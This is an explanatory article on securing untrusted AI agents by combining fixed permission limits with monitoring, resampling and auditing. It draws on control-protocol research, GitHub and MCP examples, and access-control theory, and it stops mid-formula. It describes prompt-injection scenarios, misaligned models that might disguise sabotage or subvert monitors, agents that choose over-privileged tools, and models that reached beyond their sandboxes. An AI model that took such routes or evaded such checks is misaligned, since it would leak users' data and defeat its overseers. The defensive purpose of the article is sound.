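# Fixed permission limits combined with monitoring, resampling and auditing of untrusted AI models

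## What fixed limits and active oversight each do

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as searching a mailbox, running a program, changing a file or publishing code. An organisation that uses an agent may have no good way to verify that the model will behave well, but it can still protect itself. It can set limits in advance on which systems and data the agent can access. It can also monitor the work as it happens, by checking actions before they run, asking the model for different ones, or having people review a share of them.

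Fixed permission limits come from computer security, whose main principles date from the 1970s. Active oversight of a model that might be working against its overseers belongs to a much younger field, AI control. Fixed limits reduce the work of oversight, because each permission the organisation withholds removes a kind of action that somebody would otherwise have to watch for.

### How an agent acts

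*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. For example, a user might ask an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary. The model produces only text, which the surrounding software interprets as a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and returns the result, which the model reads before making its next request. Nobody specifies the sequence of requests in advance. The mail server accepts the search because the tool presents a credential, such as a password or an access token.

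*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) offers useful terms for describing permission limits. A permission is one operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one code repository. A grant is the decision that confers permissions, and a credential lets the holder use them. An agent may use its user's authority or have its own identity. In both cases, whoever issues the credential fixes what it allows, and the model usually cannot see those limits.

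Safety depends on the agent's effective authority, meaning every operation on every resource that the model can cause, directly or through its tools and credentials. This authority can be much broader than anyone intended. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a user approves sending one summary to one recipient. The system records the approval correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server can check that credential correctly and still deliver to the wrong person.

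Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its user has access to 50 repositories, each holding one project's files and their history. The user maintains one public repository, A, contributes to another public one, D, and owns 48 private ones. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in D, which are bug reports and requests that people have posted there. The assistant needs two read-only tools on one repository for this, but a classic personal access token would give it about 40 tools on all 50. Because anyone can post an issue on a public repository, a stranger can plant an instruction there in the hope that the model will follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

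### What it means not to trust the model

An untrusted model is one whose safeguards are designed not to rely on its good behaviour. The model may still be perfectly well behaved.

One reason for caution is that training may have left the model with aims its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for this, which has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that has the right aims. The second is to assume that training may have failed and treat the model as computer security treats an untrusted insider, a person with a legitimate account whose intentions nobody can vouch for. Access control and monitoring are both part of the second line of defence.

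The other reason is prompt injection, which can make an aligned model serve someone else's purpose. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile, including the task itself and the descriptions of its tools. They also distrust any sub-agents the model starts and the servers that run its tools. They trust only the component that issues credentials, the access checks on the resources themselves, the stored policies, and an append-only log.

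A limit on access works the same way whatever prompts the attempt. If the assistant has no means of opening a private repository, it cannot do so either on a stranger's instruction or in pursuit of some aim of its own. The cause does matter for oversight, because a misaligned model may deliberately make a harmful action look ordinary.

### Active oversight

A control protocol is a deployment's set of rules for deciding which of an untrusted model's actions to run, check or block. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* adds that the measures should hold up against a model that deliberately tries to subvert them. It includes measures ranging from ordinary cyber security to AI monitors and human auditing, so permission limits can be part of a control protocol. The active part of a protocol consists mostly of monitoring, resampling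 and auditing.

In trusted monitoring, a model or program that people trust to be honest judges the untrusted model's actions, and the protocol blocks or flags those that look harmful. The monitor is often the less capable of the two models, since people may have better grounds for trusting a weaker one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, an agenda by more than 100 researchers and officials, lists as an open research problem how humans and relatively trusted weaker systems can together monitor smarter untrusted systems. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

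Resampling means asking the model for another proposed action before deciding which one, if any, to run. The same prompt can yield a different action because language models generate text partly at random. Another sample will probably be harmless if the model proposes harmful actions only occasionally, but resampling doesn't help if it proposes them every time.

In an audit, people closely examine selected actions, or run checks on them that would take too many resources to run on every action. The audit budget is the number of actions that auditors can examine in a given period. Auditors also need evidence to examine, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, which requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during the work and after it.

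Human judgement is an imperfect check on AI models. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how accurately people can audit unsafe behaviour when they are short of time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), putting a human in the loop is often impractical because decisions come too fast, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The approved requests may all have been fine, but a rate this high would also be expected if users had stopped reading the prompts.

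### What a fixed limit does differently

A fixed permission limit is a bound on what a model can do, set before the task and enforced outside the model. For example, a limit might allow a model to read the issues in repository D and do nothing else. Whether an action is allowed depends only on the operation, the resource and the credential used. Under this limit, a request to read a private repository is refused every time, however good the reason given.

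That constancy matters because attackers can exploit a defence that works only most of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it with a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data, so that the processor never runs anything stored there as a program, and ask the reader to imagine that feature working only with some probability. A checker that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search methodically for benign-looking inputs that it will miss. A language model is this kind of checker, because training it never to do something gives only a statistical assurance, which varies with what the model is reading. They think provable defences may be impossible on such a foundation.

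This is also why the limit has to be enforced outside the model. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub, applies this point to assistants that read issues. Such an assistant may judge an issue safe to process, but its verdict is text that an attacker can influence, so it should never be enough on its own to pass a security check. An agent that sorts issues needs to read and label them, but it doesn't need a token that can push code or merge other people's changes.

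A limit cannot distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one. If the owner next asks the assistant to repair a failing build in A, the assistant must be able to change the code there. The limit then allows both a sound repair and sabotage, because they are the same operation on the same resource. To tell them apart, a monitor or a person with time to spare has to read the change. Because the monitor judges each particular case, it will sometimes be wrong. A limit also blocks every action outside the granted permissions, including harmless ones.

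A fixed limit applies the same rule every time, so a badly drawn one fails consistently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for security controls because they determine what an agent can reach even if it acts beyond its intended permissions. It also mentions internal models at OpenAI and Meta that reached beyond their sandboxes, in Meta's case because of a faulty configuration.

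Three more terms describe how much a limit still allows. The blast radius of a set of permissions is the most harm their misuse could cause. If the assistant can only read the public issues in D and report to its owner, the worst outcome is a misleading summary. If it can read and write everywhere, the worst outcomes include publishing 48 private repositories. A ceiling is a set of permissions, or combinations of permissions, that the model may never hold. It covers combinations because permissions that are dangerous together can be harmless separately. For example, Parkinson and colleagues forbid any single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send information or make changes externally. A lease is a permission that expires after a stated time, whether or not the model cooperates. For example, the assistant could have write access to A for only as long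 as a build repair should take.

Limits can make oversight easier as well as less necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a benefit of sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can directly affect the world. It adds that sandboxing is not possible in some applications, because the agent has to act in the world to be useful.

### Two principles from 1975, and why agents strain them

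Most thinking about limits goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its most relevant design principles is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. In an airline's booking system, for example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, but only the boarding agent can also print a flight's passenger list. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps with audit budgets, because fewer programs hold each privilege and so fewer need auditing when someone suspects misuse.

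Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since.

They also considered replacing some of the prevention with a reliable record of every compromise, to be dealt with afterwards. They observed that computer systems seldom relied on this because a clever attacker can erase the traces. An audit of an agent's past actions has the same weakness unless the agent cannot access the log. An audit also comes too late for some harm, such as a leak of private code, which can't be undone.

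Both principles suit a program whose behaviour is settled before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, which do a fixed set of jobs. An app's developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no code that would show this, because it chooses its steps after it has received its permissions. Its task can also change from one minute to the next. To comment on an issue, it must be able to write in one comment box. If it is then asked to summarise that issue, it should be able to read but no longer to write.

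Least privilege has a deeper problem, according to Zhou and Zhang, because the privileges a task requires depend on how the agent decides to do it. An agent preparing a report might process approved records locally, or it might fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done without that plan, so limiting permissions to what the agent's plan needs will never reveal the excess. Agents also can't be relied on to choose the option that needs fewer privileges. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

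Complete mediation is hard to achieve because a single call can trigger work in other tools, other agents and outside services that a check on the original call does not cover. Effects can also come late. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that is still in a queue when the person who approved it withdraws the approval. When agents work a web browser by clicks and keystrokes, a rule about clicks does little to distinguish a click that buys something from one that doesn't. One remedy that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss is to apply the rule to the web requests that the clicks produce.

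Many practitioners now want permission limits to change with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes least privilege for agents as a scope that adjusts during the work, with explicit authorisation for any increase. However, if the model's own account of its task determines its permissions, it could gain more by giving a persuasive account. To prevent this, Parkinson and colleagues propose that the owner set an outer boundary in advance and that a separate credential issuer apply the rules for changing permissions within it. Permissions can then change during the task without exceeding that fixed boundary.

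To combine limits with oversight, a designer first has to find out what the agent can reach, since nobody can limit access they have not noticed. The designer then writes the limits, enforces them outside the model, and decides which of the remaining actions need a monitor's judgement. The limits must also fit the audit budget, which may mean tightening them until people can examine enough of what the agent can still do. Next, the designer decides when the agent may have extra permissions, and for how long. Finally, a red-team test, in which testers set an adversarial model against the safeguards, can measure how much the limits add to the oversight.

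## Finding out what the agent can reach

The inventory has to cover the agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can cause directly or indirectly. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete a database but can start a script that deletes one, the inventory has to include that deletion.

### Making the inventory

The first step is to list the agent's credentials. In a July 2026 post on least privilege for agents, Microsoft advises organisations to inventory their agents' identities and give each one a named owner and a stated purpose. For each agent, the designer then lists every password, key and token it can use, including those in configuration files. The list should also record whether the agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. Microsoft warns that investigations can stall when logs record which tool the agent called but not on whose authority.

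Next, the designer works out what each credential authorises. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token carries its owner's rights, limited by the token's scopes, which are named bundles of permissions. A token whose scope covers administering an organisation can be used for that only if its owner also has the right to do it. The designer therefore has to check both the token's scopes and the owner's current rights, and check again when the owner changes jobs.

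Many agents also connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called an MCP server offers tools and carries out the agent's calls. The server may have its own credentials and its own access to the machine it runs on. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network operations in 1,438 of them and operations on system resources in 1,237. Much of this access may be legitimate, but all of it belongs in the inventory. Someone who manipulates an agent with several servers gains the combined powers of all of them, a threat catalogued in *MCP-38* (2026).

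The fourth step is to mark each operation as read, write or administer, where administering means changing settings or permissions. One tool can contain several operations. For example, a single tool in GitHub's (2026) published list for its MCP server can add, edit and delete discussion comments. Some cases need judgement. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, sorted 3,264 tools into these three classes, and an independent rater who checked 150 agreed on 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the researchers had chosen write and the rater administer. A cautious designer would use the class with more privilege in such cases.

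Finally, the designer marks the effects that nobody could undo. The three classes don't determine which effects these are. Overwriting a file is a write, but the owner can usually restore the old version if the system keeps a history. Reading a private file doesn't change it, but if its contents then become public, nobody can make them private again.

### Where the extra authority comes from

An agent inherits some of its access from the user who starts it. Programs normally run with that user's rights, so an agent on someone's computer may be able to open whatever that person can, including saved credentials for other services. GitHub suggests keeping its server's token in an environment variable or a protected file, but notes that some applications require users to write it into a configuration file. If the agent can also run programs on that machine, it might be able to read the token.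 Shortening the list of tools the server offers would then not limit what the agent could do with the token.

Servers can also retain tokens. Android checks apps' permissions centrally, but each MCP server's developer has to write the checks for that server. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), some servers check nothing, and many obtain authorisation once, store the token and reuse it for every later call, whichever agent makes it. Fewer tie the authorisation to the caller. An unauthorised agent may therefore be able to use access that a user granted to another agent.

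A related problem is the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights induces to act for them. The resource's own check doesn't catch this, because the deputy's credential is valid. This could happen with a server mode that GitHub (2026) announced in January, which lets a company run one shared server where each request can carry the caller's own token. If a request has no token, the server uses one stored in its settings. If the stored token has broad permissions, a caller who sent no token would get more access than one who sent a narrow token.

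Authority can also pass through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. An agent might also influence a second agent by writing to a file that the second one reads. Parisel's method counts the second agent's actions as part of the first one's reach if the two sets of actions span enough of the organisation. This is deliberately cautious, since influencing an agent doesn't amount to commanding it.

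The gap tends to grow. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but keep them all when features are removed. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant broader access than they intended. An inventory also goes out of date when the tools change. GitHub's server went from version 1.4.0 to 1.11.0 between 17 June and 25 August 2026.

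### The GitHub example

In the running example, the assistant has to summarise the open issues in repository D. Suppose its user supplies a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope. According to Parkinson and colleagues, who give this example, the token opens roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The task needs two read-only tools, which in GitHub's list would be one that lists issues and one that reads an issue with its comments.

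Across the user's 50 repositories, that makes up to 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, and up to 800 of them can write. The true numbers are somewhat lower, because a few tools, such as the one that fetches the user's profile, don't act on a repository, and the user may not have full rights in D. Even so, the task needs only two of these combinations. Part of the inventory would look like this:

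| Operation | Where | Class | Can anyone undo it? | Needed for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues and comments | All 50 repositories | Read | Nothing changes, but strangers' text reaches the model | Only in D |
| Read code | All 50, including 48 private ones | Read | Not once private code has leaked | No |
| Comment on an issue | Wherever the user may comment | Write | The user can delete it, but others may have read it | No |
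| Change code | Wherever the user may write | Write | Usually, but not the effects of code that has already run | No |
| Open a pull request (a proposed change to the code) | A and D, among others | Write | The user can close it, but others may have copied it | No |

The number of tools an agent can see is a poor measure of what it is allowed to do. With a classic token, GitHub's server hides the tools that the token's scopes don't allow. With a newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub itself to refuse what the token doesn't permit. Counting visible tools could therefore make a narrower token look more powerful.

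Classic tokens are also too coarse for this task. In GitHub's tool list, reading issues and opening pull requests both require the same "repo" scope. A fine-grained token can cover chosen repositories and allow only reading, but GitHub doesn't yet let people use one to contribute to a public repository where they aren't members. A user who contributes to D as an outsider therefore needs a classic token for that work, and could easily give the same one to the assistant. Even a fine-grained token always allows reading every public repository on GitHub, so the inventory should include text from strangers well beyond D.

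### How common excess authority is

Three figures often appear in discussions of excess authority, and they measure different things. The first is that identities use only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite it from a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud permissions, which Microsoft publicised in a post announcing its identity-security features. An unused permission is not always unnecessary, since an administrator may need the right to restore a backup only once in several years. The figure still suggests that most of what an identity could do is outside its daily work.

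*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or publish code, in 213,854 repositories. It found that 99.8% of them had more privilege than they needed, because they could read and write when they only needed to read. One of the optional tools on GitHub's server starts workflows, so an agent with that tool can set off jobs that run with their own credentials.

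The third figure, already mentioned for agents' choice of tools, comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of the paper's 544 simulated tasks came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task alone. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. In more than 30% of tasks, 6 of the 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5.

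Some models chose powerful tools more often after ordinary tools returned errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The researchers built these errors in, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use. They could also be too low, because the measure leaves out cases where a model turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once, even if a second try would have worked. Many of the tested models have since been replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

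The labels from the inventory can reduce this behaviour. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added each tool's class and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description. This cut the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it. When they also instructed the models to prefer low privilege, the best result was 51.1% of tasks completed without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. A model can still ignore the labels.

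### Can anyone prove the inventory is complete?

An agent might use one permission to obtain another, and a list of its current permissions would not show this. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a general procedure could detect this risk. They modelled a protection system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. A command checks the table for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then let Joe read it.

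A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every system and every starting table, whether the table is safe.

Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. It builds a protection system that can imitate any such machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, its symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and ownership links each subject to the next. Commands copy the machine's moves and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide for every protection system whether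 a right will leak.

The theorem rules out a single procedure for all systems, but safety may still be decidable for more restricted ones. Its proof depends on commands that create a subject and give it rights in one step. Harrison and colleagues showed that if every command can make only one change, a program can decide safety by checking sequences of commands up to a certain length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the reasoning about this case and offered a correction. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because only finitely many tables are then possible, but the check may take impractically long. Other restrictions make the check quick. For a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational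 Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.

An agent's designer can impose a simpler restriction by withholding every operation that creates identities, issues credentials or changes permissions. If nothing the agent can reach can add a right, the agent's actions cannot leak one. This restriction is the main reason to mark administrative operations separately in the inventory. It must also cover tool servers and other agents, since one of them could act as a confused deputy and make the change on the agent's behalf.

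Harrison and colleagues' model can represent such indirect access. In one example, a program reads a file through a second program that has the right to read it. The command gives the first program that right and immediately removes it. This leaves the table as it was, but they still count it as a leak because data could pass in between. They also recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether it is safe. Otherwise the answer is trivially no, because an owner can always share a file. For an agent, this would mean leaving out the owner and keeping the tool servers and sub-agents.

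### Rating the blast radius

Once the inventory is finished, the designer can estimate the most harm that misuse could cause. A simple way to start is to weight each operation, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for read, 3 for write and 9 for administer, counted separately for each resource. On this scale, reading the issues in D scores 1, and reading and writing the code in all 50 repositories scores 200. Parkinson and colleagues intend the weights for ranking choices and warn against treating them as estimates of loss. The weights also don't depend on how secret the data is, so reading a published manual scores the same as reading a customer database.

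Parisel's measure combines how far apart two resources are with how sensitive they are. It arranges an organisation's resources as a tree and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If that branch is *n* levels below the top, the distance between them is 2 to the power −(2*n* + 1), multiplied by a number from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Suppose the top of the tree is GitHub as a whole, with accounts one level down and repositories below them. Before the adjustment for sensitivity, two private repositories in the user's account are 1/8 apart, while one of them and repository D, which belongs to someone else, are 1/2 apart. The measure therefore gives more weight to permissions that join the user's private code to somebody else's public project. However, two operations on the same resource are always at distance zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it, so Parisel does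 not use the measure to judge how severe an operation is.

Besides the two scores, the designer needs a description of the worst outcome, and finding it requires looking at operations in combination. This means comparing each source of sensitive data with each channel through which data could leave, and each place where the agent can write with whatever later runs or relies on what is there. Microsoft makes a similar point about an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code, where each connection looks low-risk by itself. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an agent with a broad token could leak private repositories even though its tools were working as designed.

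A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the assistant has. Removing its write tools, 16 of the 40, would make it much safer if it had no other way to send data out. But it could still read all 50 repositories, so if someone later gave it a tool that could send messages or contact outside websites, it could leak the same private code as before. A designer who rates each new tool separately would miss this, so adding even a minor tool means rating the whole list again.

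## Writing the limits and enforcing them outside the model

Once the inventory shows what the agent can reach, the designer has to decide how much of that access the agent should keep. One fixed list of permissions rarely suits an agent with varied tasks, because a list that covers all of them gives the agent more access than any one task needs. Parkinson and colleagues divide the decision into a baseline, an envelope and a ceiling.

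### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

The baseline is the set of permissions the agent holds by default. The envelope is the largest set anyone can grant it without changing the policy, so it always contains the baseline. The agent's owner sets the envelope, and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling, which overrides both the baseline and the envelope.

In the GitHub example, the baseline lets the assistant read issues in A and D. The envelope adds reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. The assistant has to request anything beyond the baseline, and each grant is a lease that uses up part of a budget. The ceiling forbids deleting repositories, making administrative changes, and combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an external channel. Without the ceiling, the envelope would let the assistant read a private repository and then open a pull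 request on D, where anyone could see the code.

The inventory records which effects are irreversible, which helps sort permissions into these levels. A time limit does little to contain a leak, because a leak can happen in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that permissions whose misuse cannot be undone either go in the ceiling or require approval for each use.

In *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends setting the baseline by starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires, using logs of past access as a guide. If the model is untrusted, somebody should check the resulting permissions, because the logs record what the agent chose to use, and an agent that habitually picks powerful tools would appear to need them. AWS also warns against widening an agent's permissions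 after an access error without first checking whether the attempt was legitimate.

### How several policies combine

Several policies usually apply to an agent's request. If the request succeeds only when all of them allow it, the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of what the policies allow.

A permissions boundary in AWS sets the most that a user or role can do, but grants nothing itself. (A role is an identity that a program can take on temporarily.) AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows everything in three services, for file storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only permission policy lets her create new users. She can't create users, because the boundary doesn't cover that, and she can't use the three services, because no policy grants them.

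The boundary still holds when the permission policy is wrong, so if someone widens an agent's role by mistake, the agent gains no permissions outside the boundary. An administrator can narrow a temporary session further with a session policy. For agents, AWS advises putting broad limits on the role and operation-specific limits on the session. Limits that depend on the user belong at the resource, which can check a token that identifies the user.

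There is an important exception to the intersection rule. AWS distinguishes an explicit denial, where a policy forbids an operation, from an implicit one, where a policy merely fails to allow it. An explicit denial always wins. An implicit denial may not, because a resource can have a policy of its own that grants access directly to a session in the same account. Let R be what the role's policy allows, B what the boundary allows, S what the session policy allows, G the grants that resources make directly to the session, and D everything that any policy explicitly denies. The effective permissions are then

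((R ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ G) \ D

where the last symbol means "except for". Organisation-wide policies, which limit every request in an account, can reduce this further.

AWS illustrates the exception with a user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a store of logs but doesn't mention the service that holds passwords and keys. He can't write to the log store even if its own policy allows him to, but he can read a secret if that secret's own policy allows it. A designer who wants a fixed limit in AWS should therefore explicitly deny the forbidden actions, because leaving them out of the boundary may not be enough.

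A boundary on an agent also doesn't automatically limit what the agent creates. In the same example, an administrator lets an employee called Zhang create users, but only with a specified boundary that he can't edit or remove. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. But the specified boundary is wider than his own in one respect, so he can create a user with access to stored files that he can't open himself. An agent that could create identities would have the same kind of indirect access.

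### Limits on combinations

The limit on combinations in the GitHub example comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable form of checking.

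Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail to a stranger. Removing any one of the three properties stops the leak. The developer can admit only emails from trusted senders, run the assistant without private data, or have a person check any draft addressed to someone outside a trusted list.

The rule is a defence against prompt injection, so it needs adapting for a model that may have harmful aims of its own. Such a model could leak private data without any instruction from a stranger, so filtering its input would not be enough. Yet one of Meta's examples, a coding agent that can read and change internal systems, has safeguards only on its input. A cautious designer can treat an untrusted model as if it always had untrusted input. The rule then forbids combining sensitive data with an external or state-changing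 channel unless someone supervises. If every change counted, this would rule out most unsupervised work on private code. Parkinson and colleagues give an example of a milder version, in which only writes to public repositories count as an external channel.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If the agent opens a private file and then loses access, the text stays in its context, which the model uses to produce its next output. Parkinson and colleagues therefore attach a property to the session as soon as the agent receives a permission that carries it, and keep it there until the session ends and the software discards the context.

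A simulation with invented numbers illustrates this. While the assistant is summarising issues, a planted instruction leads it to get access to eight private repositories. All of this access ends shortly after minute 110. At minute 125 the assistant asks to open a pull request on D, and the ceiling blocks the request because the session still counts as having sensitive data. The ceiling would have allowed the request if the system had checked only the permissions held at that moment.

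The agent must not be able to get rid of a property by opening a new session. In this design, only the component that issues credentials can create a session, and it does so when an owner starts a task. Sub-agents inherit the session's properties. The method still fails if memory or cached files remain after the session ends, or if the agent passes data to an unrelated program that the record doesn't cover.

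Lasting properties also block some legitimate work. Once the assistant has read public issues and private code, it can't publish anything, even if its owner wants to move that code to a public repository. The owner then has to approve an exception, or have a trusted process clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then read internal data in the same session, provided that it permanently switches off external communication before it reads the data. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling would refuse this, because the session would already have the other two properties. Meta's order prevents leaks because the agent can no longer send anything out by the time it has private data. A designer who wants to allow this sequence needs a rule that takes account of the order of events.

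### Where to enforce the limits

All these rules need a mechanism outside the model that can stop a request. Designers can place it at several points between the model's output and the resource, and its position determines what information it has.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow a chat tool only when the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the work goes on. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. A change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no calls that the old ones didn't, and any other change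 needs approval.

In tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of prompt-injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The researchers had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The attackers could alter only what the tools returned, so the tests don't measure how well Progent would contain a model with harmful aims. Its check would work the same way against such a model, but someone other than that model should write the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

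An organisation can also give Progent fixed general rules, which apply before the rules for the task. A call that the general rules forbid is always blocked. But a call that they explicitly allow goes ahead even if the task's rules would have blocked it, so the result is not always an intersection of the two sets of rules. An organisation that wants one should use the general rules only to forbid calls.

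A call's arguments don't always show which resources it will access. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application maps its calls to the resources they need. For example, a calendar can organize events by year, month and day, and map a request for January's events to read permission on January. AC4A blocks the call unless the permissions the user has granted cover everything it needs.

AC4A can't verify the application's translation. If a call reads events up to mid-February but the application reports only January, AC4A will allow the call with a permission for January alone. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see, but anything that nobody has linked to a resource stays visible.

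*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks information as it moves between components. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply regardless of individual programs' settings. It labels tools, agents and databases with properties such as whether their content is trustworthy, and keeps a graph of how information has passed between them. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that can write or execute something sensitive. This helps against confused deputies. For example, if a text message leads a messaging agent to ask a settings agent to uninstall an app, the graph shows the whole chain, whereas a check on the last call would show only the settings agent using its own tool.

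SEAgent also handles memory well. It clears both the agents' context and the graph after each round of work, and if it later brings back an old item, it restores that item's connections too. Clearing the graph alone would let an instruction from one round influence the next without any record of where it came from.

SEAgent stopped all the attacks in the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used, but some of its design choices would be risky with an untrusted model. Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when outside input prompts them to, and SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. It also checks the most specific rules first. If a user chooses to always allow a pattern, SEAgent writes a specific exception that takes priority over the general ban. A fixed limit needs prohibitions that no exception can override.

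Checks on tool calls may miss what a program does once it is running. A process sandbox can restrict the files and other resources that the program uses, whichever tool started it. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this general kind. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser agent's web requests. But it is hard to connect low-level events to what the owner cares about. For example, the sandbox might record only that a program has written to a file, which could be a harmless draft or part of a software release.

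A network allowlist lets a machine connect only to named sites. If the assistant needs GitHub, the list has to include it, and then the list can't stop the assistant from publishing private code there. Meta suggests a tighter rule for a travel assistant, under which it may visit addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it constructs itself. This is safer because the assistant could put private data in an address it constructs.

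The designer can also put the limit in the credential. With some tokens, the holder can add restrictions before passing them on but can't remove any. An agent could give a sub-agent a token for reading a single repository, and the sub-agent couldn't widen it. However, these limits apply to each token separately. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two sub-agents to do it, each with permission to buy one. Both sub-agents stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the purchase before making it.

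A restriction can also get lost on the way from a policy to a credential, as in the earlier example where approval to email one person became permission to send mail in general. Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

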